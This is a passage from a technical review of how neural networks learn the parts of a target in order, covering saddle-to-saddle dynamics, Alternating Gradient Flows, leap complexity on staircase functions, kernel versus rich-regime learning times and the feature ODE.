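With larger random initial weights, the plateaus gradually became less distinct, but at intermediate scales the networks still learned solutions of approximately increasing complexity.

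A further experiment separated the size of the initial weights from their structure. In linear networks that started from large low-rank weights plus a small perturbation, the loss fell exponentially at first, then showed plateaus and sharp drops. When the initial rank was exactly what the target required, the loss fell exponentially throughout training, but the network still ended with the low-rank solution typical of feature learning, so exponential decay does not prove that training is lazy.

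### Alternating Gradient Flows

The number of units in use does not determine what each new unit computes. To predict what each one computes, *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) uses an algorithm that approximates the training of two-layer networks from small initial weights. The algorithm divides the neurons into active ones and dormant ones, whose weights are too small to affect the output. All neurons start dormant.

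Let r(x) be the residual, the target minus the network's current output. The utility of a dormant neuron with weights θ is the average product of its output and the residual:

U(θ) = E[f_θ(x) · r(x)].

Utility is high when the neuron's output would correct the network's present errors. Dormant neurons barely change the residual, so each evolves independently of the others. Its weights turn towards a direction of higher utility, while their overall length grows according to

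d‖θ‖/dt = κ‖θ‖^(κ−1) U,

with U evaluated at unit length. The exponent κ is the number of weights multiplied together in the neuron's output near zero. It is 2 for a linear neuron, which gives exponential growth, and 3 for a quadratic one, which gives the v² growth of the earlier example.

The first neuron to reach length one becomes active. All active neurons then adjust together, reducing the loss sharply until it stops falling. The new residual changes the utility of every dormant neuron, and the next round begins. Active neurons can also shrink and become dormant again.

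Kunin and colleagues prove that the algorithm matches gradient flow for diagonal linear networks, in which each input has its own pair of weights, as the initial weights approach zero. For fully connected linear networks, they conjecture that each stage ends at the best fit of the next higher rank. The conjecture covers inputs with unequal variances, whether or not the inputs and the target are aligned, and its predictions fitted their simulations well in both cases.

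They also applied the algorithm to linear self-attention trained on regression problems, where the network receives a sequence of example input-output pairs and must predict the output for a new input. A dormant head has the highest utility when its key and query weights line up with the highest-variance input direction that no active head covers. This maximum utility is proportional to the square of that variance, so the network learns the principal axes of the inputs in order of decreasing variance.

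This limits the role of chance in the quadratic case. The initial weights determine which head becomes active first and how soon, but the data determine what that head learns, as long as one direction clearly has the highest utility and the heads have time to align with it. If two directions tie, the initial weights also determine which one the network learns first.

### Fourier features in modular addition

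The clearest nonlinear prediction from Alternating Gradient Flows concerns modular addition, in which sums wrap around at p, as hours do on a clock. With p = 12, 9 + 5 = 2. Kunin and colleagues encode each number a by cyclically shifting a fixed list of p values, the template, by a places. The network receives the encodings of a and b and must output the template shifted by a + b. It has one hidden layer, whose neurons square their inputs.

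A discrete Fourier transform splits the template into waves of different frequencies, each with a coefficient that gives its size. Kunin and colleagues prove that a dormant neuron's initial utility is highest when its weights form waves at the frequency with the largest coefficient, with suitable phases. There are no other local maxima, so almost every starting direction leads to such a maximum. The maximum utility is proportional to the cube of this largest coefficient.

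Once a group of at least six such neurons has fitted this frequency, the utility for the remaining neurons keeps the same form, but without that frequency. The next group then fits the frequency with the next largest coefficient. The network therefore learns its Fourier features in decreasing order of coefficient size.

In a simulation with p = 20 and 18 neurons, the template contained three waves with coefficients of 10, 5 and 2.5. Gradient descent learned them in that order, close to the predicted times. Each drop in the loss is proportional to the square of the coefficient, so the first removes 76% of the initial loss and the third 5%. The minimum wait for a feature is inversely proportional to the cube of its coefficient, so halving the coefficient makes the minimum eight times longer if the largest dormant neuron has the same initial size.

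This result goes beyond linear networks, which cannot represent modular addition, but it relies on the task's cyclic symmetry to make the utility function solvable. The proof also treats each group of neurons as activating together, whereas the algorithm activates neurons one at a time.

The predicted order also depends on the encoding. Earlier work on modular addition mostly used one-hot encoding, in which a single entry is 1 and the rest are 0. All nonzero frequencies of this encoding have coefficients of the same size, so the theorem does not rank them. If a network learns them in some order, that order must come from something else, such as the initial weights.

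### Where the theory of stages stops

Two-layer tanh networks show why small initial weights are not enough to make a network learn one unit at a time. Near zero, tanh is almost a straight line, so the units first align along one direction, as in a linear network. In a linear or ReLU network, units with proportional weights then stay proportional and act as a single unit. But because tanh(2z) is not 2 tanh(z), proportional tanh units compute functions of different shapes once the weights are large enough for the curvature to matter. The units then receive different gradients, and their weights stop being proportional.

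Zhang and colleagues trained a network of 50 tanh units on a target made from two tanh units. The weights aligned along one direction, as expected, but the theory could not predict what happened after the first drop in the loss. They conclude that tanh networks probably do not move from saddle to saddle in general. The expected stages did appear with z tanh(z), which is also smooth but has a quadratic leading term near zero, so smoothness alone does not explain the tanh result.

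Large random initial weights cause a different failure, because they almost certainly lie far from every manifold with low effective width. Some architectures also have no intermediate saddles. For example, a linear network with a single output can represent every linear function with one unit, so it needs no more units after the first stage.

The quadratic analysis also does not cover ordinary attention. It requires a head's response to be zero when its key and query weights are zero, but because of the softmax, the head still averages over the sequence.

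Much of the theory is heuristic even where it applies. The analysis of time scales covers only two-layer networks, and a proof of the full sequence of saddles from small random weights exists only for diagonal linear networks. Zhang and colleagues found stages in simulations of three-layer linear and ReLU networks and of a small linear transformer, but they did not determine whether a deep network adds a unit in one layer, several layers or all of them.

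### The first stage in deep networks

Two other theories cover deep nonlinear networks, but only as the weights first move away from zero. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, study the escape directions, along which the weights grow without turning. Each direction has a characteristic speed. In the fastest one, the weight matrices are closer to rank one in deeper layers, with the second singular value in layer ℓ at most of order ℓ^(−1/4) times the first.

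The early layers need not have rank one. Bantzis and colleagues give a counterexample with eight points evenly spaced on a circle and alternating labels. For a three-layer ReLU network, the fastest escape with rank one in every layer has a speed of about 0.414, compared with 0.5 for a solution with rank two in the first layer. In simulations of this early phase, wider networks were more likely to find the faster solution. A deep ReLU network can therefore start using several first-layer neurons at once, even if its later layers pass on only one direction.

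Bantzis and colleagues trained a six-layer network on handwritten digits and observed two distinct saddles. After the first escape from a saddle, one singular value dominated each layer, and a second became prominent towards the end of training. They conjecture that each later stage widens the narrowest part of the network by one dimension, but their proof covers only the first escape. They saw more distinct plateaus with six layers than with four, and suggest that ReLU networks may need depth as well as small weights to show clear stages.

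Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, derive how long the first plateau lasts for smooth activations, including tanh. Their networks have a single output. The first r layers start with weights of size ε and the others with weights of order one. If Γ is the length of the vector of correlations between the inputs and the target, the escape time is proportional to

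- 1/Γ when r = 1
- log(1/ε)/Γ when r = 2
- ε^(−(r−2))/Γ when r is 3 or more.

When all layers start small, r equals the number of weight matrices, and the plateau's length depends on the initial weights and correlation in the same way as in a deep linear network. With four small layers, halving ε makes the plateau about four times as long. Adding layers of ordinary size changes only the constant factor, which the theory doesn't give.

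Rawal and DeWeese fitted the constant on one condition and used it to predict the others. The predictions agreed closely with results on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images, and they also held for ordinary gradient descent and for training on small batches. The tanh counterexample is therefore compatible with a linear law for the first departure, and difficulties arise only after that.

The result for targets with several nonlinear features gives less support to learning-order predictions. When the output is a single number, the network leaves the first saddle by growing along one direction, and its overlaps with the features grow together, in ratios fixed by the target and the inputs. One feature may cross an absolute threshold before another, but no plateau separates them.

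The features can also cancel each other out. Across 18 test conditions, Γ predicted the escape time with an average error of 0.8%, while a sum of the features' individual strengths, which ignores cancellation, was off by 49%. If the linear correlations cancel completely, the escape depends on higher-order terms that the theory leaves out. How the network later separates the features is also an open question.

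### What carries over from linear networks

Of the four claims, the one about the shape of the loss curve transfers most widely, because saddles from narrower networks exist in every architecture that Zhang and colleagues consider. Learning in stages still requires the right initial weights and a unit response that keeps the network near an invariant manifold. Kunin and colleagues acknowledge that loss curves in practice are not always visibly stepped, and suggest that a smooth curve may still consist of many small transitions, but one cannot confirm this from the total loss alone.

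The general theory predicts that the number of units in use will rise, but not which function the network will compute with them. Even a linear network with ten modes has 45 fixed points of effective width two, one for each pair of modes, and determining which one training approaches is an open problem in general. Ranking features therefore requires a calculation for the specific task, as in modular addition. The ranking may also need updating after each stage, because every new residual changes the utilities. This matters most for targets such as staircase functions, whose later parts build on earlier ones.

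Predictions of how long learning takes hold only in part. The inverse dependence on correlation holds for the first escape of smooth deep networks, up to an unknown constant, but the dependence is steeper in the quadratic examples. A feature half as strong as another has a minimum wait four times as long in linear self-attention, where strength means input variance, and eight times as long in modular addition, where it means the Fourier coefficient. In both cases the wait also depends on the initial size of the units, so the data alone do not determine the learning times.

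Linear and nonlinear networks learn different features, but the same method can find them, at least in two-layer networks that start from small weights. The method is to calculate which function a single small unit would learn from the current residual, then repeat the calculation once the network has learned that function. This gives singular directions in a linear network and waves in the modular-addition network. For most tasks nobody can solve the utility function by hand, and in shallow ReLU networks even finding the fastest escape direction is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known for the worst case.

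## Targets whose parts build on one another

Once a network has learned one part of a target, its new features can help it learn another part much faster. This cannot happen with a fixed kernel, because the error in each of its modes decays independently. The difference is largest on staircase functions, where a kernel and a feature-learning network can learn the same parts in opposite orders.

### Staircases, merged staircases and leaps

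The simplest setting has d input variables, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The target depends on only a few of them, called z₁, z₂ and so on, and nothing in the architecture or the initial weights indicates which ones. Any such target is a weighted sum of products of distinct variables. These products are uncorrelated, so each is a separate part of the target. The degree of a product is the number of variables in it.

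The basic staircase function of degree four is

z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄.

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022) define a broader class of targets in *The merged-staircase property*. A target has this property if one can order its products so that each adds at most one new variable. For example, z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ qualifies because its last product adds no new variable. The target z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₃z₄ does not, because z₃z₄ adds two.

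They studied wide two-layer networks in the rich regime, trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time. Such a network can learn a target from a number of examples proportional to d only if the target has the merged-staircase property. It can learn almost all targets with the property from that many examples. The exceptions are symmetric targets such as z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₁z₂z₃, where each neuron's weights on the three variables stay equal. Almost any change to the coefficients breaks the symmetry.

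A year later, *SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) introduced the leap, a measure that also applies to targets outside this class. A target's leap is the largest number of new variables that any one of its products adds, with the products ordered to make that number as small as possible. A staircase has leap 1, while z₁z₂z₃z₄ on its own has leap 4. The target z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆z₇ also has leap 4, because its last product adds four variables.

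They conjecture that a fully connected network needs about d^max(leap − 1, 1) steps of SGD, with one new example per step. Each step takes about d operations per neuron, so the total training time would be about d^max(leap, 2). Both formulas leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

With Gaussian inputs, Hermite polynomials replace the products, and a repeated variable counts each time it appears. The third Hermite polynomial of z₁ therefore has leap 3. Directions also matter more than individual coordinates. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) analyses a target that is the sum of two ReLU neurons. The direction halfway between them has leap 1, and the direction that separates them has leap 2. The gradient is therefore larger along the halfway direction at the start of training, so the network learns this shared direction before the one that separates the neurons.

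### How one variable leads to the next

Consider a hidden neuron with input weights w and activation function σ. Early in training, when the network's output is still close to zero, gradient flow on the squared loss changes the neuron's weight on input xᵢ at a rate proportional to

E[f(x) σ′(w·x) xᵢ],

where f is the target and E is the average over inputs. If d = 100, the initial weights are about 1/√d = 0.1 in size. The term z₁ changes w₁ at a rate of order 1. The term z₁z₂ changes w₂ at a rate roughly proportional to w₁, which is about 0.1. For z₁z₂z₃, the rate for w₃ is proportional to w₁w₂, or about 0.01, and for the quartic term the rate for w₄ is about 0.001.

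The weight w₁ therefore grows first. When it reaches order 1, the growth rate of w₂ also reaches order 1, and once w₂ has grown, w₃ speeds up in the same way. The argument requires an activation function whose higher derivatives do not vanish at zero. On a staircase, the neurons that have already grown along z₁ learn z₂, whereas in the algorithm of Kunin and colleagues, the neurons that grow at each stage are ones that are still small.

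An isolated product such as z₅z₆z₇ takes longer to learn. Each of its three weights starts at 0.1 and grows at a rate proportional to the product of the other two, which is initially about 0.01. No other term increases these weights, so all three must grow together, roughly according to dw/dt = w². This takes about 10 units of time, or √d, compared with about one unit for each step of the staircase.

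Sampling noise widens the gap. Suppose each step has size η and uses one new example. After T steps, training has covered ηT units of time, and the random errors add up to about η√T. To learn the isolated product, ηT must reach √d while the errors stay below the size of the initial weights, 1/√d. The ratio of training time to error is √T, so √T must be about d, and T about d². For the staircase, ηT only has to reach order 1 with the same limit on the errors, so T ≈ d. Abbe and colleagues use this kind of calculation to explain why a product of k new variables takes about d^(k − 1) steps when k is at least 2.

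### A target whose learning order reverses

Take d = 100 and the target

z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ + z₅z₆z₇.

A kernel method fitted to n examples can produce only combinations of n fixed functions, one for each example. The relevant variables could be anywhere among the 100 inputs, so the method must be able to fit any of the 161,700 possible cubic products, which are uncorrelated with one another. It therefore needs on the order of 161,700 examples, and this number grows as d³, where d is the number of inputs. There are about 3.9 million quartic products, and their number grows as d⁴. The lower-degree terms of the staircase do not reduce the number of examples needed.

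The table gives scaling estimates as powers of d, without constants or logarithmic factors. For the network columns, we assume that the leap conjecture applies to each part separately.

| Part of the target | Kernel: examples | Network: examples, one per step | Network: operations per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | d = 10² | d = 10² | d² = 10⁴ |
| z₁z₂ | d² = 10⁴ | d = 10² | d² = 10⁴ |
| z₁z₂z₃ | d³ = 10⁶ | d = 10² | d² = 10⁴ |
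| z₁z₂z₃z₄ | d⁴ = 10⁸ | d = 10² | d² = 10⁴ |
| z₅z₆z₇ | d³ = 10⁶ | d² = 10⁴ | d³ = 10⁶ |

The kernel learns the isolated cubic before the quartic, but the network learns them in the opposite order. For the kernel, terms that need more samples also take longer to train. If the inputs have a total variance of 1, the eigenvalue formula gives a product of k different variables an eigenvalue proportional to d^(−k), so its learning time grows as d^k.

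The two cubic terms have the same coefficient and input variances, so the kernel learns them at the same speed. The network learns z₁z₂z₃ about 100 times sooner than the other cubic term because it already has features for z₁ and z₂. Within the staircase, however, both methods learn the terms in order of degree, so an experiment that used only a staircase would show a large difference in learning times but no difference in order.

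Adding a term can make a target easier to learn. A network needs about d³ steps for z₁z₂z₃z₄ alone but only about d for z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃z₄, while a kernel needs about d⁴ examples for either. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for a task that chains together k given permutations and k hidden ones. A transformer can learn the task from a number of examples polynomial in k if the data include shorter chains, either in order of difficulty or mixed together. If the data contain only full-length chains, any learner limited to polynomially many statistical queries (estimates of averages over the data) needs a number of examples exponential in k.

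Simulations support the scaling. Abbe and colleagues trained a network of 100 neurons on the four-term staircase with d = 100, and it learned the terms in order of degree. In their 2023 paper, they used 300 neurons and a target with products of 1, 5, 9 and 14 variables, each containing the one before. The network learned the four products in roughly d, d³, d³ and d⁴ steps, which matches the scaling predicted for leaps of 1, 4, 4 and 5. A kernel method would need on the order of d¹⁴ examples to learn the last product.

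### What the proofs cover

The 2023 theorem on training time applies to a narrower setting than the conjecture. The inputs are Gaussian with equal variances, and each example is used only once. The network has two layers and a smooth activation function. Training fits the first layer and then the second, and each step in the first phase ends by projecting the weights back into a fixed range. Each product in the target must contain the previous one and add a leap of at least 2. The theorem gives the total number of steps, which depends on the largest leap. Abbe and colleagues derive separate times for the individual leaps only when the leaps increase during training, and this requires varying the step size. In their simulations, networks trained without these modifications still learned in stages.

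This theorem does not cover the example above, which has binary inputs, leaps of 1 and an isolated product. The 2022 results do imply the example's learning order. In the limit they describe, the weights on z₅, z₆ and z₇ stay at zero while the number of examples is proportional to d. The isolated term then has no effect on the other weights, so the network can learn the whole staircase without learning z₅z₆z₇. The estimate of d² examples for the isolated term is still a conjecture in this setting.

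Lower bounds provide further support. A correlational statistical query is a noisy estimate of the average of the label times some function of the input. Abbe and colleagues proved that methods restricted to such queries have complexity of at least order d^leap on binary inputs. They proved a weaker bound, of order d^(leap/2), for Gaussian inputs. SGD on single examples does not exactly fit this restriction, so these bounds do not prove that it must be this slow.

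The 2022 proof bounds the number of examples by d times a factor that grows as e^(e^P) for a staircase with P variables. For P = 4, this factor is about 5 × 10²³. The true factor may be far smaller, but the theorem gives little indication of whether d = 100 is large enough for the scaling to apply.

A network can also find the variables without fitting the target well. In one of the 2023 simulations, a two-layer network quickly aligned with all three variables of a staircase on Gaussian inputs but had trouble fitting the separate products. A five-layer network reached a better fit faster. When a term counts as learned therefore depends on whether the threshold applies to the weights or to the output.

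The problem worsens as the number of relevant variables grows. The target z₁ + … + z_P + z₁z₂⋯z_P has leap 1 for any P, but a product of many variables may be hard to compute even after the network has found them all. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) uses a related class, hierarchical staircase functions, which also accounts for how many earlier products combine to form each new one.

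### Repeated data, other losses and unequal variances

The leap conjecture assumes that every step uses a new example. Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024) found in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* that repeating the same batch can remove the need for the extra steps that a large leap otherwise requires. A gradient step on an example changes a neuron's response to it by an amount that depends on its label. On the next pass, the gradient therefore contains the input multiplied by a nonlinear function of the label.

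Suppose the label is z³ − 3z, the third Hermite polynomial. The label is uncorrelated with z, but the cube of the label is correlated with it. With 5,000 input dimensions and 15,000 examples, a neuron trained twice on the same batch aligned partly with the right direction, while a neuron trained on fresh batches did not. Dandi and colleagues proved that, with reuse, a number of examples proportional to d is enough for a large class of Gaussian targets, whatever their leap. This disproved a side conjecture by Abbe and colleagues that reuse could lower the requirement only to about d^(leap/2).

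The isolated product in the worked example, z₅z₆z₇, is an exception. Reversing the signs of z₅ and z₆ together leaves it unchanged, so no function of the label correlates with z₅ alone. Dandi and colleagues show that a network does not learn a product of three Gaussian variables in any fixed number of steps on a batch of this size.

More specialized methods can still learn such a product from relatively few examples when the inputs are Gaussian, because the square of the label correlates with z₅². *Learning sum of diverse features* (2024) describes an algorithm that transforms the labels to reduce the leap to at most 2. It then needs only about d examples, up to logarithmic factors, to learn a polynomial in a fixed number of directions. With binary inputs, z₅² is always 1, so squaring the label does not help.

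Changing the loss can have a similar effect to reusing data. The gradient of the squared loss is linear in the label, whereas that of the absolute loss depends only on the sign of the error. Joshi, Misiakiewicz and Srebro (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning Sparse Functions with Statistical and Gradient Queries*, give the example

z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₄ + z₁z₃z₄ + z₂z₃z₄.

This target has leap 3 under the squared loss and takes on the order of d³ gradient queries to learn, but with the absolute loss it takes only about d. The target is 4 if all four variables are +1 and −2 if exactly one is −1. Over all inputs, the large and small values cancel, so the target has zero correlation with z₁. The absolute loss discards the sizes of these values, which leaves a correlation of −1/8 between z₁ and the sign of the target.

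The reversal in the worked example still holds if the loss changes. Under the criterion of Joshi and colleagues, z₅z₆z₇ has a leap of 3 on binary inputs for any loss, because of the same sign symmetry that limits what reusing batches can do. Many other targets lack this symmetry, so predicting their learning order from the leap also requires knowing the loss and how often training repeats the data.

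Unequal input variances can remove the reversal, because they also change the order in which the kernel learns. If the inputs are Gaussian, with a variance of 0.1 for each of z₁ to z₄ and 0.001 for each of z₅ to z₇, the eigenvalue formula gives c(4) × 10⁻⁴ for the quartic and c(3) × 10⁻⁹ for the isolated cubic. The kernel then also learns the quartic first, unless c(3) is at least 100,000 times c(4). *Learning between the peaks* (Rizzi, Wortsman Zurich and Loureiro, 2026) analyses kernels on inputs whose variances follow a power law. If the variances decline slowly and the target lies mostly along high-variance directions, the error can drop at sample sizes that are fractional powers of d. With equal variances, it drops only at whole powers.

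Unequal variances also change how much training networks need. *Learning a Single Index Model from Anisotropic Data* (Braun, Ha and Imaizumi, 2025) studies a single neuron learning a target that depends on one direction. The number of examples SGD needs there depends on an effective dimension, set by the variances, rather than on the number of inputs, d. For staircases, *A "feature ODE" describing the learning behavior of shallow MLPs* (Turnbull, Ottlik and Simon, 2026) proposes equations in which the time of each step depends on the variances, but it gives no closed formula for those times. If an effective dimension also replaced d for staircases, reducing it from 100 to 10 would cut the network's estimated gap between the two cubic terms from a factor of 100 to a factor of 10.

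## Experiments that measure learning order in small nonlinear networks

To measure a learning order, an experimenter has to divide the target into parts, track the network's fit to each one and choose a threshold for counting a part as learned. This is easiest with small networks and artificial targets, because the experimenter writes the target and knows its parts. In some experiments one network learns all the parts together, so learning one part can help or hinder learning another. In others a separate network learns each part, which rules out these interactions.

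### Several parts in one network

Saxe and colleagues ran the earliest test alongside the solution of the two-layer linear network. They built a dataset of 32 items with 1,000 properties each by passing values down a binary tree and occasionally flipping them, so items on nearby branches share most of their properties. They trained a network with tanh hidden units from very small weights and projected its responses onto the modes of the dataset throughout training. The growth of the seven modes they plotted closely followed the linear formula, with some delay.

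One network learned all the modes, so they could compete for hidden units. But the input patterns were orthogonal, so a linear network could also fit the whole target, and the measurement tracked only linear modes. The experiment shows that a nonlinearity can leave the learning order of the target's linear parts unchanged, but it did not test parts that only a nonlinear network can fit.

*An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) trains a single two-layer network on a target that combines many nonlinear tasks, or skills. Each skill is to compute the parity of three particular input bits. Extra control bits show which skill an example belongs to, and the frequencies of the skills follow a power law. The network learned five skills in separate abrupt rises. A solvable model, calibrated only on the first rise, predicted the other four. The order is unsurprising because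 the skills differ mainly in frequency, so the timing is more informative.

### Polynomials of Gaussian inputs and images

*Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* tests the kernel's ranking most directly. It uses fully connected ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 8,192 units. In the basic set-up, the inputs come from a 200-dimensional Gaussian whose variance in the i-th direction is proportional to (i + 6)^(−1.7). Other runs use CIFAR-5m, a much larger, computer-generated version of CIFAR-10.

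Each target was a single Hermite polynomial, such as z₁, z₁z₂ or (z₁² − 1)/√2, where zᵢ is the i-th principal coordinate rescaled to variance 1. The Hermite formula gives each target's kernel eigenvalue before training. Each network was trained with SGD on 1,024 fresh examples per step until its mean squared error reached 0.1, which is 10% of the target's mean square of 1. The learning time was the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

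Random batches make the measured error fluctuate, especially for high-degree polynomials, and a batch with unusually low error could end a run too early. The experiment therefore used a moving average of the error with a half-life of about seven steps. Small changes to the threshold made no significant difference.

For both Gaussian inputs and images, the learning time was roughly proportional to λ^(−1/2), where λ is the kernel eigenvalue. Changing the width, learning rate, batch size or input variances had no noticeable effect on this exponent. Making the network shallower lengthened all the learning times by about the same factor.

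A separate check confirmed that the features changed. The matrix W₁ᵀW₁, where W₁ is the first weight matrix, measures how strongly the hidden layer responds to each pair of input directions, and it stays constant in a lazy network. In runs with ten input dimensions, its entries grew for the directions that the target depends on. The initial kernel therefore ranked these targets correctly even for networks whose features changed.

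Each data point in this experiment comes from a different network trained on one polynomial, so the experiment ranks whole targets by difficulty and cannot show whether features help one another or compete for the same units. The experiment by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues with eigenfunction labels has the same limit. All the targets here were also equal in size, so for linear features the results cannot distinguish the kernel's ranking from that of a small-weight linear network.

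### How richness changes the gaps

The same experiment varied the regime by dividing the network's output by a richness parameter. Training is lazy when this parameter is far below 1 and "ultra-rich" when it is far above 1, meaning that the hidden activations change before the output does. The main runs used a value of 1. The exponent depended on the regime, and the table shows what each exponent implies for a pair of targets.

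| Regime | Learning time proportional to | Ratio of times if eigenvalues differ 100-fold | Ratio of times if eigenvalues differ 2-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazy | λ^(−1) | 100 | 2 |
| Rich | λ^(−1/2) | 10 | 1.41 |
| Ultra-rich | about λ^(−0.4) | about 6 | about 1.32 |

The order is the same in all three regimes, but smaller gaps between learning times make it easier for effects that the eigenvalues don't capture to reverse it. When two eigenvalues differ by a factor of two, reversing the order would require such an effect to double the shorter learning time in a lazy network, but to increase it by only 41% in a rich one.

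Kernel theory predicts the lazy exponent. *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics* treats the rich exponent as fundamental too, but suggests that −0.4 would probably change with other training settings. In the lazy runs, the constant function took noticeably longer to learn than the trend predicts, probably because those runs used a very large learning rate.

The richness parameter and its learning-rate rules come from *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength* (Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues, 2024). They varied richness over ten orders of magnitude in fully connected networks, convolutional networks, ResNets and vision transformers, all trained on images. The best learning rate grew as the square of the richness parameter in the lazy regime, but only as its 2/L power in very rich feed-forward networks with L weight matrices.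 Comparisons of learning times across regimes must correct for this difference in learning rates, but ratios of learning times within one regime are unaffected if all targets use the same learning rate.

In very rich networks, the loss stayed flat for a long time, then dropped, sometimes in several steps. When Atanasov and colleagues rescaled time to account for richness, these networks followed very similar paths early in training. Their losses, outputs and internal representations also largely agreed late in training. This suggests that learning order stops depending on richness once richness is high enough, although the researchers did not track separate parts of the target.

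During the long plateau, the last layer's kernel was already aligning with the task. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021) had named this effect silent alignment in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, where they found it in networks with small initial weights and white inputs. The tangent kernel changes shape while it is still small and the loss has barely changed, and afterwards it only grows in scale. The trained network then computes the same function as kernel regression with its final kernel.

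A kernel can describe what such a network learns even when the initial kernel would give the wrong ranking. But this kernel exists only after the plateau, so it cannot be used to make predictions before training. Silent alignment is also weaker when the inputs have unequal variances, as they do in most real data.

### The feature ODE

Turnbull and colleagues replaced the two-layer network with a simpler model whose training they could reduce to a few equations, which they call the feature ODE (ordinary differential equation). The model multiplies the inputs by a trainable matrix, uses a fixed operation to form all products of the results, and combines those products with trainable output weights. The model is a kernel method whose kernel can adapt, because the matrix can stretch the input directions that matter.

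For simple targets, only a few numbers change during training. Let aᵢ be the stretch of direction i, and b the output weight for a term of the target. If the target is one Hermite polynomial with degree kᵢ in direction i, the loss is

L = ½ (1 − m · b · a₁^k₁ · a₂^k₂ · …)².

The constant m is the square root of the eigenvalue that the Hermite formula gives when every stretch is 1. Training starts with b = 0 and every stretch at the same value a₀.

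Gradient flow on this loss conserves aᵢ² − kᵢb², so the stretches grow along with the output weight:

aᵢ² = a₀² + kᵢb².

While the error is still close to 1, b grows at the rate m · a₁^k₁ · a₂^k₂ · …, which is slow at first and speeds up as the stretches increase. Integrating this rate gives the learning time. For polynomials of degree two or more, one can rewrite the result as

t ≈ C a₀ / √λ,

where λ is now the polynomial's eigenvalue in the model's initial kernel, and C is a number that depends on how the polynomial divides its degree among the directions. For linear targets, C also contains a logarithm that changes slowly with λ.

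This is the inverse-square-root law of the rich regime. If a₀ is so large that the stretches barely change, learning occurs only in b. The error then decays at rate λ, which gives the inverse law of the lazy regime. The same equations therefore produce both exponents seen in the polynomial experiment, although the model has one hidden layer and that experiment used two.

Turnbull and colleagues do not derive the feature ODE rigorously from the network. The ODE assumes that no input direction has a large variance, so that low-degree terms settle before high-degree terms have moved. It also excludes some simple targets, such as z₁ + z₂, for which the matrix would start to mix the two directions.

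The case for the prediction is mainly empirical. Two-layer networks with 8,192 units and 100 input dimensions closely followed the predicted loss curves on the linear and quadratic targets tested. Learning times matched the predictions very well for linear targets and slightly less well for quadratic targets in high-variance directions. Turnbull and colleagues did not test single polynomials of higher degree, because the predicted training times were too long.

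The feature ODE also covers terms that share a network. For the staircase z₁ + z₁z₂, the loss has one squared error per term, and a₁ appears in both errors. Learning z₁ increases a₁, which speeds up the learning of z₁z₂.

The networks' losses fell in roughly the predicted steps and times on staircases with two and three terms. But each result comes from a single random start, and the steps appeared only when the input variances were far apart. In the two-term case, the first direction had about 1,000 times the variance of the second. The predictions became less accurate with larger variances and a smaller learning rate. This is a concern because a smaller learning rate should bring training closer to gradient flow.

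### Near ties and unequal sizes

The network learns some polynomials faster than others with the same eigenvalue because their C is smaller. For a pure square such as (z₁² − 1)/√2, C is π/(2√2), or about 1.11. For a mixed product such as z₁z₂, it is π/2, or about 1.57. The network therefore learns the square √2 times faster than a mixed product with the same eigenvalue. The square uses the same stretch twice, so that stretch receives twice the gradient and grows faster. Simulations by Turnbull and colleagues support this prediction.

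Their formulas imply that the kernel's order can reverse, although they do not report this result. When the mixed product has a larger eigenvalue than the square, a kernel method learns the product first. In the feature ODE, the product's learning time divided by the square's is √(2λ_square/λ_product), so the square is learned first whenever the product's eigenvalue is less than twice the square's.

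The next table applies this to the variances in their single-polynomial simulations, which were proportional to (i + 6)^(−1.8). Each row compares the product z₁z₂ with the square of one direction.

| Square of | Eigenvalue of z₁z₂ ÷ eigenvalue of the square | First in a kernel method | Learning time of z₁z₂ ÷ learning time of the square, feature ODE | First in the feature ODE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
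| Direction 2 | 1.27 | z₁z₂ | 1.25 | Square |
| Direction 3 | 1.94 | z₁z₂ | 1.01 | Square, barely |
| Direction 4 | 2.84 | z₁z₂ | 0.84 | z₁z₂ |

The formulas fit quadratic targets slightly less well for these directions, which have the highest variances, so the 1% difference in the second row means little. But similar reversals should occur among directions of lower variance. The product of directions 20 and 21 has a 7% larger eigenvalue than the square of direction 21, yet the feature ODE predicts that the product takes 37% longer to learn.

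The range of possible reversals widens with degree. According to the same formulas, a polynomial of degree k in one direction takes 1/√k times as long to learn as a product of k different directions with the same eigenvalue, so it can be learned first even if its eigenvalue is up to k times smaller. No simulations have tested this prediction for degrees above two.

These results don't contradict the square-root law, because a factor of 1.4 would look like scatter around a trend that covers several orders of magnitude in eigenvalue. The law reliably ranks targets whose eigenvalues are far apart, but it is unreliable for pairs whose eigenvalues differ by less than a factor of two.

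Unequal target coefficients could cause much larger reversals. In the feature ODE, the time to learn a fixed fraction of a term is proportional to 1/(v√λ), where v is the term's coefficient in the target and λ is its eigenvalue. In a kernel method, this time does not depend on v. Suppose one term has a quarter of the eigenvalue of another term of the same type, but three times its coefficient. The first term takes four times as long to learn as the second in a kernel method, but only two thirds as long in the feature ODE.

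This extends the earlier conflict between features A and B, which are both linear, to nonlinear parts of a target. It is again an inference from the formulas, but one could easily test it by repeating the polynomial experiment with targets of different sizes and setting the threshold as a fraction of each target's size.

### Where neurons specialize

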